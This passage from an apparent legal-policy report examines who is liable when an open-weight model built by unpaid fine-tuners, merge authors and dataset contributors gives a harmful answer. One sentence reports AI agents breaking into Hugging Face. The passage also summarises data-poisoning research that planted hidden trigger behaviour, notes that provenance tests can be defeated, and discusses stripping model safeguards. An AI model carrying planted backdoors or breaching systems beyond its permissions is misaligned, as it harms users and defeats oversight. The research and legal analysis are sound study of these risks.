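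Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. When they named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching a list, nearly every reported derivation was real. The test is therefore better at confirming a suspected derivation than at searching a hub for unknown ones.

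The choice of controls matters a great deal. With four controls picked at random, the proportion of correct reports fell to 55 per cent on one set of models and to below 10 per cent on another that included specialised models. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that two medical models may give similar answers merely because both are medical. An expert in the painkiller case could mistake that similarity for evidence that one model was derived from the other. The models they tested had at most 4 billion weights, and many popular derivatives are far larger.

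An expert who has the weights can compare them directly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples a small fraction of a model's weights and looks for the same patterns in known base models. In the main test, it identified the right parent for all thirteen derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a search for one base model's descendants among three million models would wrongly flag about 30,000.

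These results also come from models whose makers were not trying to deceive anyone. Nikolić and colleagues exclude people who alter a model to defeat the test, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks can defeat such comparisons. A model trained on another's answers (distillation) shares no weights with it, so comparing their weights does not reveal the link. Companies also dispute the results. In 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of a Huawei model had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in one of Alibaba's, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party was able to rerun it.

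### What merging does to the evidence

Many of these tests look for a single parent, and a merge has several. When a merge author averages the parents' weights, each parent counts according to its share:

*W* = *s*₁*W*₁ + *s*₂*W*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*W*ₙ, where *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

*W*₁ is the first parent's table of weights and *s*₁ is its share in the merge. Suppose the merge author in the painkiller case gave the Brazilian model a share of 0.5 and the other two models shares of 0.3 and 0.2. If one weight is 0.20 in the Brazilian model, 0.10 in the second model and −0.40 in the third, the merged weight is 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.08 = 0.05.

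A model merged from others by averaging can still be traceable to them. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that the internal behaviour of a merge had a similarity of at least 0.95 to that of each parent, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *FNF* (2026) also describes tracing a merge back to the three models that went into it. Marks that a developer plants in a model are less dependable. In the experiments in *DNF* (2026), marks based on ordinary-sounding prompts largely vanished after merging, though marks based on rare words survived.

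It is harder to find every ancestor without also naming models that aren't ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that picks the closest candidate, sets it aside and tests again until none of the remaining candidates stands out. With two true ancestors among fifty candidates, it found both 96 per cent of the time and named 2.1 models on average. But those ancestors were successive generations of one family, like a parent and a grandparent, so the result is only indirect evidence about merges.

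Bin Adil and Aamir went further and estimated how much each parent model contributed to a merge. Parents usually come from the same base model and are almost identical, which makes their shares hard to separate, so the researchers subtract the base model from the merge and its parents and compare only the changes made by fine-tuning. For a merge called Monarch-7B, whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were too alike for it to certify that Monarch-7B was a merge.

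They tested only three published models in this way, and one test revealed a serious weakness. The expert must supply a list of possible parents, and when the true parent was missing from the list, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool did not classify the model as a merge, but a careless expert could read that number as proof against someone who had nothing to do with the final model.

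A parent model's share of the weights in a merge does not measure blame, because a parent with a share of 0.2 may supply all of a harmful behaviour and a parent with a share of 0.5 may supply none of it.

### When each of two parents would have been enough

To find out what a parent contributed to a harm, an expert would rebuild the merge without it and run the same tests again. Suppose that a merge includes two safeguards-removed models, A and B, made by different people, and that the expert gets these results:

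| Version of the merge | Harmful requests it complies with |
|---|---|
| With both A and B | 60% |
| Without A | 58% |
| Without B | 57% |
| Without either | 4% |

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose someone gets dangerous instructions from the merge and injures a person with them. Assuming that removing a parent can only make the merge refuse more, 58 of every 60 successful requests (97 per cent) would still have succeeded without A, so A's maker can argue that the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway. B's maker can make the same argument with a figure of 95 per cent. Both makers can therefore escape liability on this test, even though 56 of every 60 requests would have failed with both models removed.

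The merge author has a weaker excuse, having chosen both A and B. They could still argue that a determined criminal would have downloaded another uncensored model, but that wouldn't help if the victim was an ordinary customer of a company that had built its product on the merge.

These percentages summarize many requests, but a court has to decide about a single one. An expert could take the actual prompt from the deployer's logs and run it several hundred times on each version of the merge, but only if the deployer had kept the logs and someone still had the exact model files.

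Courts have dealt with similar problems before, but their best-known solutions fit this one unevenly. The first is **material contribution**. In 1956 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a claim by a steelworker whose lungs had been damaged by dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He needed to show only that the dust his employer was to blame for had made a more than negligible contribution to the disease. Applied to the merge, the answer depends on the starting point. Adding A to a merge that already contains B raises compliance by 2 points, which looks negligible, but adding A to a merge with neither raises it by 53. The figures for B are 3 and 54. An expert could average the two figures for each model, attributing 27.5 points of the 56-point rise to A and 28.5 to B. Economists use this calculation, the Shapley value, to divide joint gains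 and costs, but a court would not have to accept it. The comparison with dust is also imperfect, because dust damages lungs gradually, whereas a model either answers a request or refuses.

An American rule fits more closely. If two fires join and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough, each person who started one counts as a cause. A without B produces 57 per cent compliance and B without A produces 58 per cent, so each comes close to being enough. By that reasoning, both makers caused the injury, but the claimant would still have to prove that each had a duty and was careless.

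Under **joint liability**, the traditional rule that the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill also adopts, the claimant could collect the full loss from either maker. If the loss is $1 million, A's maker used a real name and nobody can find B's maker, then A's maker owes the whole sum and has no practical way to recover half of it from B's maker. Many American states now limit defendants to their own share in at least some cases. Using the averages above, A's maker would then owe about $491,000 and the claimant would lose the rest. The traditional rule is better for victims, but it penalises contributors for being easy to find.

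**Market-share liability** began with DES, a drug doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer, but they could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, with each liable in proportion to its sales. The rule doesn't help with the merge, because the expert already knows that both A and B are in it. It could matter if a firm had used one of three near-identical uncensored models and kept no record of which. If the three had 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 downloads, their makers would bear 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the loss. But downloads are a poor substitute for sales when the makers earned nothing, and uncensored models are rarely as interchangeable as pills made to one formula. Most American courts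 have also declined to extend the rule to other products.

### Tracing a harm to a dataset

According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a model inherits the training data of every model it descends from. The Polish contributor's dataset is therefore part of the history of the Brazilian model, the merge and anything others build on the merge, even if none of their descriptions mentions the dataset.

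Research published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that a few bad entries can affect a model even when they are a tiny share of its training data. The researchers planted documents in the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to make each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

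*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what hobbyists do. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. More complicated behaviour may also need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviour would survive the safety training that companies normally do before release, and they found that further training on clean data could weaken it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted in models that act as agents appeared in at most 1.4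 per cent of prompts when the planted material was 0.01 per cent of the training data or less, though each result came from a single training run.

The finding weakens the defence that a dataset was too small a part of the training data to matter, but it doesn't prove that the Polish contributor's few wrong answers caused the overdose. The researchers wrote their documents to teach one behaviour, while a few accidental mistakes, each perhaps wrong in a different way, may have no lasting effect. The contributor also copied the answers from public forums, so a stranger could have planted them, or the Chinese company could have collected the same posts for its base model.

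Several research groups are trying to trace a model's answers back to the training examples that produced them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that a new method can connect harmful answers to individual training examples, although earlier methods struggled with models of modern size. Neither side in a lawsuit should put much weight on such a result alone. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the desired claim. *DataDignity* (2026) presents its own tool as an aid to human reviewers, not an automated way to assign legal responsibility.

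A simpler experiment may be more persuasive in court. Training an adapter takes little computing power, so an expert could repeat the Brazilian fine-tuner's work without the wrong answers and see whether the new model still gave the wrong dose. The expert would need the original data and settings, which the fine-tuner may not have kept or, as a possible defendant, may not want to hand over.

### What an investigator could establish about each contributor

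Fine-tuners are the easiest contributors to link to a harm when the base model is known, because an expert can put the same question to both models. If the Chinese base model gives a safe dose 99 times in 100 and the Brazilian fine-tuned version gives a dangerous one 40 times in 100, the fine-tuning is very likely to blame, whatever the exact cause in the data. If no base model is declared, an investigator would have to rely on tests of whether one model was derived from another. These can support a suspicion but would be weak evidence alone, especially against someone who had altered the model to defeat them.

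The public evidence is thinner for merge authors. An expert can sometimes work out which models went into a merge and in what proportions, but this has been demonstrated on only a few models, and it depends on having a good list of candidates. A merge author's responsibility is still easier to state than that of the people who made the parent models, because the merge author chose the models in a single decision. The makers of the parent models can often blame each other, and a claimant may need a court to relax the ordinary test of causation before any of them can be held liable.

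If the dataset is still online, anyone can search a contributor's entries for the wrong dose. Proving that those entries changed a model several steps away is much harder, and would usually require help from the people who trained on them.

These techniques can link one model file to another, and perhaps to an account, but none of them identifies the person responsible, so an investigator still has to rely on the hub's login records. A contributor who wanted credit will probably be identifiable whichever kind of work they did, but one who took care to hide from the start probably won't be, at least in a civil case. The technical evidence is also strongest when the contributor was honest about the model's parents and kept the training files, so better tracing methods will help most in identifying people who weren't hiding.

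## What open-source liability law asks of unpaid contributors

Even if the patient's lawyers in the painkiller case identify the merge author and their expert shows that the merge produced the wrong dose, the merge author can still argue that someone who gives a file away for free owes nothing to a stranger in an Irish hospital. Free software authors have worked on that understanding for decades and write it into their licences. Whether a court would agree depends on who is suing, whether the contributor made money from the work and which country's law applies.

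### What an "as is" clause does

Most free software comes with a licence that offers it "as is". The MIT Licence, one of the most widely used, lets anyone use, copy and change a work, but disclaims every warranty and all liability for damages. The Apache 2.0 licence does the same except where the law forbids it, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. The Creative Commons licences that people often attach to datasets contain similar terms.

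The disclaimer in an open-source licence removes the promises of reasonable quality that many legal systems imply when goods are supplied. It also commits the person who downloads the work not to claim compensation from its author. Courts don't always enforce that commitment in full. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability in advance for harm they cause on purpose. But German lawyers commonly treat a free licence as a gift, and the giver of a gift is liable only for intent or gross negligence.

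None of this binds the patient. A licence is an author's permission to someone who wants to use the work, and Apache's clause limits what the author owes "to You", meaning whoever exercises the permissions. The patient never copied the merge, and the German firm cannot waive the patient's right to sue. The House of Lords decided a similar point in 1932. May Donoghue said she had found the remains of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend bought her in a Scottish café. She had no contract with anyone, but the Lords decided that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to the person who drank its product.

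A disclaimer is more effective against someone who received it with the advice before relying on that advice. In 1963 the House of Lords rejected a claim over a misleading credit reference because the bank had given it "without responsibility" and the claimant knew that. A warning against medical use on a model's page could therefore help a contributor defend a claim by a firm that had read it. But the warning would also be evidence that the contributor had foreseen medical use.

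The clause helps contributors most after the patient has won. Suppose the German firm pays €200,000 and then asks the merge author to contribute. The firm did download the merge under a licence that excluded liability, so the merge author could probably enforce those terms unless they had been grossly negligent or worse.

### Security rules for software that nobody sells

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. According to its preamble, commercial activity includes charging a price, charging more than cost for technical support, and requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to the software's security or compatibility. Accepting donations also counts if they exceed the cost of the work and the author intends to make a profit. A fine-tuner who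 spends €400 on rented chips and receives €300 in tips is therefore outside the Act, while one who charges subscribers for early access to new models is probably covered.

An individual who adds code to a project that someone else is responsible for is exempt. Uploading free software to an open repository, releasing new versions regularly or accepting a company's financial support does not by itself make the work commercial.

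The Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source stewards", which Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, describes as foundations, non-profits and companies that support open-source projects without directly selling them. Article 24, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), requires a steward to write and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of security flaws and voluntary reporting of them. The Act exempts stewards from its administrative fines. Only a legal person, such as a company or foundation, can be a steward, so a hobbyist who maintains a popular model alone cannot be one, but an association that several hobbyists set up to maintain a model for business users might be.

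Some provisions of the Cyber Resilience Act began to apply in September 2026, and the rest follow in December 2027, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, by the law firm BCLP. BCLP also quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers that code reads, so lawyers could argue about whether a model on its own is software. In the painkiller case the argument would hardly matter, because a wrong dose is not a security flaw.

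### Product liability and the end of the exemption

The law that matters most to the patient is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces one from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product however the supplier delivers it.

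The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a defendant to disclose documents, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of this, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works.

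An unpaid contributor faces none of this. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting it on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. If a manufacturer builds the free component into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the component's author, is liable for the component's defects. The German firm and the merge author fit these roles almost exactly.

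Many open-weight models are not open source under the directive, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, found that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 fails the software industry's definition on several counts, such as excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbidding certain uses. Anyone who fine-tunes Llama has to pass on its licence. The licence probably doesn't matter for an unpaid fine-tuner, though, because the directive covers only products supplied commercially, and a hobbyist's upload is not supplied that way.

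The exemption ends when the contributor charges a price, or collects users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Giving a product away can also be commercial if it serves a business, as in a sponsorship campaign. Some hobbyists take paid commissions, which would be hard to describe as non-commercial.

A contributor who earns €1,200 a year from twenty subscribers paying €5 a month takes on a manufacturer's liability for injuries, with no upper limit. An "as is" clause is no defence, because the directive forbids excluding or capping liability by contract. The most a very small software business can do is get the firm using its component to agree not to recover from it any compensation the firm pays.

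A person who changes someone else's product can also become its manufacturer in law, if the change is substantial and the person then supplies the result commercially. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee.
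- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals would seem to meet both conditions. But a careful developer of an open-weight model will have predicted that people would remove its safeguards, so the change would not count as unforeseen. To avoid that result, Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the AI Act's concept of substantial modification should apply instead, so that anyone who becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive.

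A modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that the change did not affect. This defence is less useful to a fine-tuner than to someone who replaces a car's brakes, because fine-tuning may affect every answer the model gives.

Dataset contributors can also argue that their data is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The directive gives the content of media files and e-books as examples, and a list of questions and answers about medicines looks much more like an e-book than a program.

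A directive does not bind private people until their country writes it into national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that date. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania followed in June 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted twelve more states with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which exempts non-commercial open-source software, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October. Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability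 Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

Ireland's progress matters most in the painkiller case, because EU rules normally apply the law of the injured person's home country if the product was on sale there. Reed Smith listed Ireland among the states that had not yet published a draft. If Ireland is late, its judges will have to keep using a 1991 Act that does not mention software, and interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

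### The one-third rule in the AI Act

The AI Act does not clearly state when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider with duties of their own, so the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a modifier becomes a provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

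If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The lower threshold is based on 10²³ because that is the Commission's usual cutoff for a general-purpose model. The draft guidelines had set that cutoff at 10²².

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

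operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a contributor fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens, about as much text as eighty novels. That takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is about 3.3 × 10²², some 70,000 times more. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in eight minutes but would need more than a year to reach the threshold.

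The gap can be wider still when the original figure is known. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The number of weights cancels out because it is the same on both sides, so the contributor would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many as in the example.

A merge takes even less compute. Averaging three models of this size needs about five operations per weight, or 4 × 10¹⁰ in all, and arguably involves no training. Abliteration needs little more than running the model on a set of prompts. The rule therefore excludes practically every hobbyist, including those who make models with their safeguards removed.

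Orrick notes that computation is not the only possible criterion, so the Commission could in theory treat a small but dangerous change as significant. Hacker and Holweg think it should. In their example, someone fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The original developer did not make the change and the person who did is not a provider, so nobody has to assess the new risk. They would keep the computing threshold but add a short, structured check of what could go wrong, and would treat anyone whose change brought a major new risk as a provider. That would usually include people who edit the weights to remove refusals.

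Their test reflects the danger better than a count of operations does. But every fine-tuner would have to run and understand it, and people who strip safeguards on purpose are unlikely to bother. The Commission's rule is more practical because a hobbyist can apply it in a minute.

A contributor who crossed the threshold would take on duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of those duties unless they pose systemic risk. Orrick reports that the Commission lets such a licence include reasonable safety restrictions, so a contributor could forbid dangerous uses without necessarily losing the exemption.

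Enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that the Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks later. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the recipients.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, as a companion to the product liability directive. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced what an AI system produced, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. For people who used AI in a personal, non-professional capacity, the presumption would generally have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated.

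The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made causation easier to prove, but claimants would still have had to find a duty in national law. Its withdrawal therefore made little difference to whether unpaid contributors have a duty.

The argument returned to the European Parliament in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists, who belong to the Commission president's majority, called the directive's withdrawal a big mistake and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development, and compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right,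 replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But Uuk counts Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among the critics who see gaps in the law.

All of them were talking about companies. A revived directive might still affect hobbyists, as the 2022 text would have, because general rules about fault normally apply to individuals as well as companies.

### Free software in American courts

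The United States has no general exemption for free software, but strict product liability applies only to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. This excludes most hobbyists, such as someone who posts fine-tuned models for free in their spare time.

American courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating wild ones they had picked. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas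 it expressed. A wrong dose from a health assistant doesn't fit neatly under either case, because the harm came from information, but a program made up or repeated that information.

Negligence law ordinarily requires people whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, whether or not they are paid, and courts have long held that volunteers can be liable for helping badly. A 1997 federal law protects volunteers from many negligence claims, but only when they work for a non-profit organisation or a government body, so it does not protect someone who merges models on their own.

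A negligence claim against a contributor faces two large obstacles. Courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which rules out much of the damage that bad software does. If a criminal used a model with its safeguards removed, whoever removed them would argue that the criminal was responsible for the crime. That argument is weaker if a careful person would have expected such a crime.

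Experience with ordinary software suggests that claims against individual contributors are rare. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free security software OpenSSL that exposed hundreds of thousands of websites. A German doctoral student had introduced it by accident while contributing to the project. He gave interviews under his own name, and no court is known to have held him liable. But the losses were mostly financial and spread over many victims, so his case is a poor guide to what would happen if a named contributor's model put someone in hospital.

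### Tulip Trading and the Bitcoin developers

*Tulip Trading v van der Laan* is the closest an English court has come to deciding what unpaid developers owe to strangers. Tulip Trading is a Seychelles company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. According to Tulip, hackers broke into Wright's home computer network in Surrey in 2020 and removed the private keys, the secret numbers needed to move bitcoin, for about 111,000 coins worth roughly $4.5 billion when the company sued in 2021.

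Nobody had identified the hackers. Tulip instead sued sixteen defendants abroad, nearly all of them individuals who had worked on the software for Bitcoin or related networks. It argued that they controlled the software and therefore owed owners a duty to write a change that would let Tulip recover its coins. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of contributors, many of them volunteers, and that they could not make anyone adopt such a change because the people who run the network could refuse to install it.

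Because the defendants lived abroad, Tulip needed the court's permission to sue them in England, and had to show that there was a serious issue to be tried. In March 2022 the High Court decided there was none. Mrs Justice Falk did not think owners could realistically be said to entrust their property to a fluctuating and unidentified body of developers. She also rejected a duty of care in negligence, because the loss was purely financial, the complaint was mostly that the developers had failed to act, and the number of people who could make similar claims had no clear limit.

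The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss, with whom the other two judges agreed, thought that Tulip had a realistic argument that the developers were fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests before their own. The argument ran as follows:

1. The developers of a network are a clear enough group to owe duties.
2. They have taken on a role in which they make decisions on behalf of other people about property that those people own.
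3. The owners have therefore entrusted the property to their care.
4. So the developers must not use their position for their own benefit, and may sometimes have to act, for instance by changing the code to rescue an owner's coins.

Birss accepted that the claim could succeed only if the law developed significantly. But the claim went ahead because the two sides disagreed about how much control the developers had, and judges prefer not to settle a new point of law on assumed facts. The disclaimer in the MIT Licence, which covers the main Bitcoin software, did not prevent this.

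The duty never went to trial. In a separate case brought by a group of cryptocurrency companies, the High Court ruled in March 2024 that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto. Its full judgment in May found that he had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip dropped its claim the same year. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore remains authority that the duty is arguable, but no English court has decided whether it exists.

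The reasoning does not apply well to AI models. Nobody entrusts property to fine-tuners, and they cannot change copies that other people have downloaded, whereas Bitcoin's developers can at least offer everyone an update. However, the High Court counted it against Tulip that its loss was financial, and a contributor whose model had injured someone could not rely on that point.

The case also shows how heavily a weak claim can burden a volunteer, since the developers spent about three years defending it. In 2022 Jack Dorsey, a Twitter co-founder, helped set up a legal defence fund for Bitcoin developers, which took on this lawsuit first. People who merge models as a hobby can't count on similar help.

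### Who owes anything in the painkiller case

If all three contributors were unpaid, the Cyber Resilience Act and the new product liability rules impose no duties on any of them, and all three would fall well below the AI Act's threshold. They could still be liable for ordinary negligence, normally under Irish law because the injury happened in Ireland. An Irish judge would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the contributor and the patient were closely enough connected, and whether it would be fair to impose a duty.

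The Polish contributor probably owes the patient nothing, because two other people and a company chose to use the dataset before it affected anyone's health, and each could have checked it. The contributor does have a clear duty to the people who wrote the forum posts. Posts about medicines can reveal their writers' health, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts publishing such details if readers could identify the writers. Being unpaid does not remove this duty. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice applied the earlier data protection law to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had mentioned a colleague's injured foot on her home page. If the contributor were a pharmacist, professional duties might apply as well.

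The Brazilian fine-tuner faces a greater risk of liability. Anyone who trains a model on questions about medicines can foresee that somebody will act on the answers, and checking fifty doses against a reference book would take an evening. A court could well find that the fine-tuner owed the patient a duty of care, though the patient would have to overcome the objection that the German firm had its own chance to test the product. If the fine-tuner had charged for the model in Europe, the new directive could make them liable without proof of carelessness.

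The merge author used a model with its safeguards removed, which looks reckless but matters only if the original model would have declined to name a dose or sent the patient to a pharmacist. The patient asked an ordinary question, and a model with its safeguards intact might have given the same wrong dose.

What the merge author learned after publication may matter more. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search suggestions were defaming someone, even though software had produced them. They expect courts to treat people who fine-tune or publish AI models in a similar way. An Irish court would not have to follow a German one, and a hobbyist has far fewer resources than Google, but taking down a model page is easy. The patient would have a much stronger claim if a user had reported dangerous doses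 to the merge author in March and the merge was still online without a warning when the German firm downloaded it in June.

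## Whether professional standards can bind people outside any profession

An Irish judge would have to reason from general principles to decide whether a hobbyist owed the patient a duty of care. A pharmacist who gave the same wrong dose across a counter would clearly owe one, and the patient could also complain to the pharmacists' regulator, which can end a career without a lawsuit. Some legal scholars want AI developers to have a profession of their own that holds them accountable in the same way. Most contributors belong to no profession, so the idea helps only if a legislature or a court could bring them into one, or if a looser arrangement could provide some of the same accountability.

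### How a profession disciplines its members

Medicine is the clearest example, and licensed engineering works in much the same way. Both have:

- an entry qualification, usually a degree, an exam and a period of supervised practice
- a register, where anyone can look up a practitioner by name
- a reserved activity, such as prescribing drugs or approving the design of a bridge, which the law forbids to people who are not on the register
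- a standard of care, by which colleagues and courts judge the work
- a board that can suspend members or strike them off.

The elements depend on one another. Losing a licence is a serious penalty only because unlicensed people are barred from doing the work, and a board can find the person responsible because the register lists their real name.

Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, describes how American medical boards investigate complaints, take some to a formal hearing and allow appeals. A board can revoke a licence, restrict it to certain work, impose a fine or order retraining. Many boards lack the staff and money to oversee doctors properly, and the public often sees them as slow, secretive and lenient.

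In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may decide that a whole trade has been careless. In a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury traditionally asks only whether the doctor departed from what competent doctors customarily do, and other doctors must testify to what those customs are. Engineers now get less of this protection. Bryan Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, reports that as the science of building improved, American courts came to treat the customs of architects and engineers only as evidence of reasonable care.

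Engineering has another rule that matters for models assembled from strangers' work. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided instead that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it, including other people's work. Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences.

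### The proposals for AI developers

The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it when the examiners dropped it in 2019. Few wanted the licence because few needed it to get work.

Sharma would make the licence compulsory for anyone who builds commercial AI products. A federal board that included engineers and members of the public would set the qualifications, write technical and ethical standards and discipline people who broke them. Whoever gave a product final approval would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the safety testing, as the engineer was in Kansas City. Sharma also expects individual liability to create a market in malpractice insurance, so victims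 would not end up suing people who couldn't pay.

Hobbyists would mostly fall outside this scheme, as Sharma intends, because the licence is for people who offer the public an expert product or service. Sharma compares open-source contributors to doctors who research new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practising medicine. The comparison is a little generous, because anyone can download a fine-tuned model and use it immediately, whereas a laboratory does not give experimental drugs to the public. Sharma leaves open whether other kinds of regulation should cover hobbyists.

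Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, doesn't think a professional standard of care requires a licence. In his view, courts should defer to an occupation's customs when three things are true: bad outcomes are unavoidable even in competent hands, they come from real uncertainty in the field, and society can't do without the service. He argued in 2020 that software development met all three conditions. Courts had long refused to treat programmers as professionals, and he thought a malpractice standard would bring them under some legal scrutiny more fairly than letting jurors second-guess every bug.

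Sharma believes that courts will not defer to AI engineers' customs until the engineers have a formal licence and mandatory standards. Choi replies that courts first applied the malpractice rule to doctors when medicine had little prestige and much infighting, and that the rule pushes a field to work out its standards. Contributors to open-weight models are unlikely to be licensed, so any professional standard that covered them would have to come from a court in the way Choi describes.

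By 2024 Choi was less sure about AI. He argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that training a neural network involves less discretion than writing software, since developers mostly reuse standard tools and can measure their errors more easily. He also doubted that society depended on AI yet. For the time being he preferred strict liability, which American law once applied to flying. The main American summary of tort law classed aviation as ultrahazardous in 1938, when aircraft were unreliable and most people could live without them. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi expects courts to move to reasonable care where experts agree on good practice, and to a malpractice standard where they don't. AI has spread quickly since he wrote, which weakens his doubt that society depends on it.

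### Whether the elements fit a fine-tuner, a merge author or a dataset contributor

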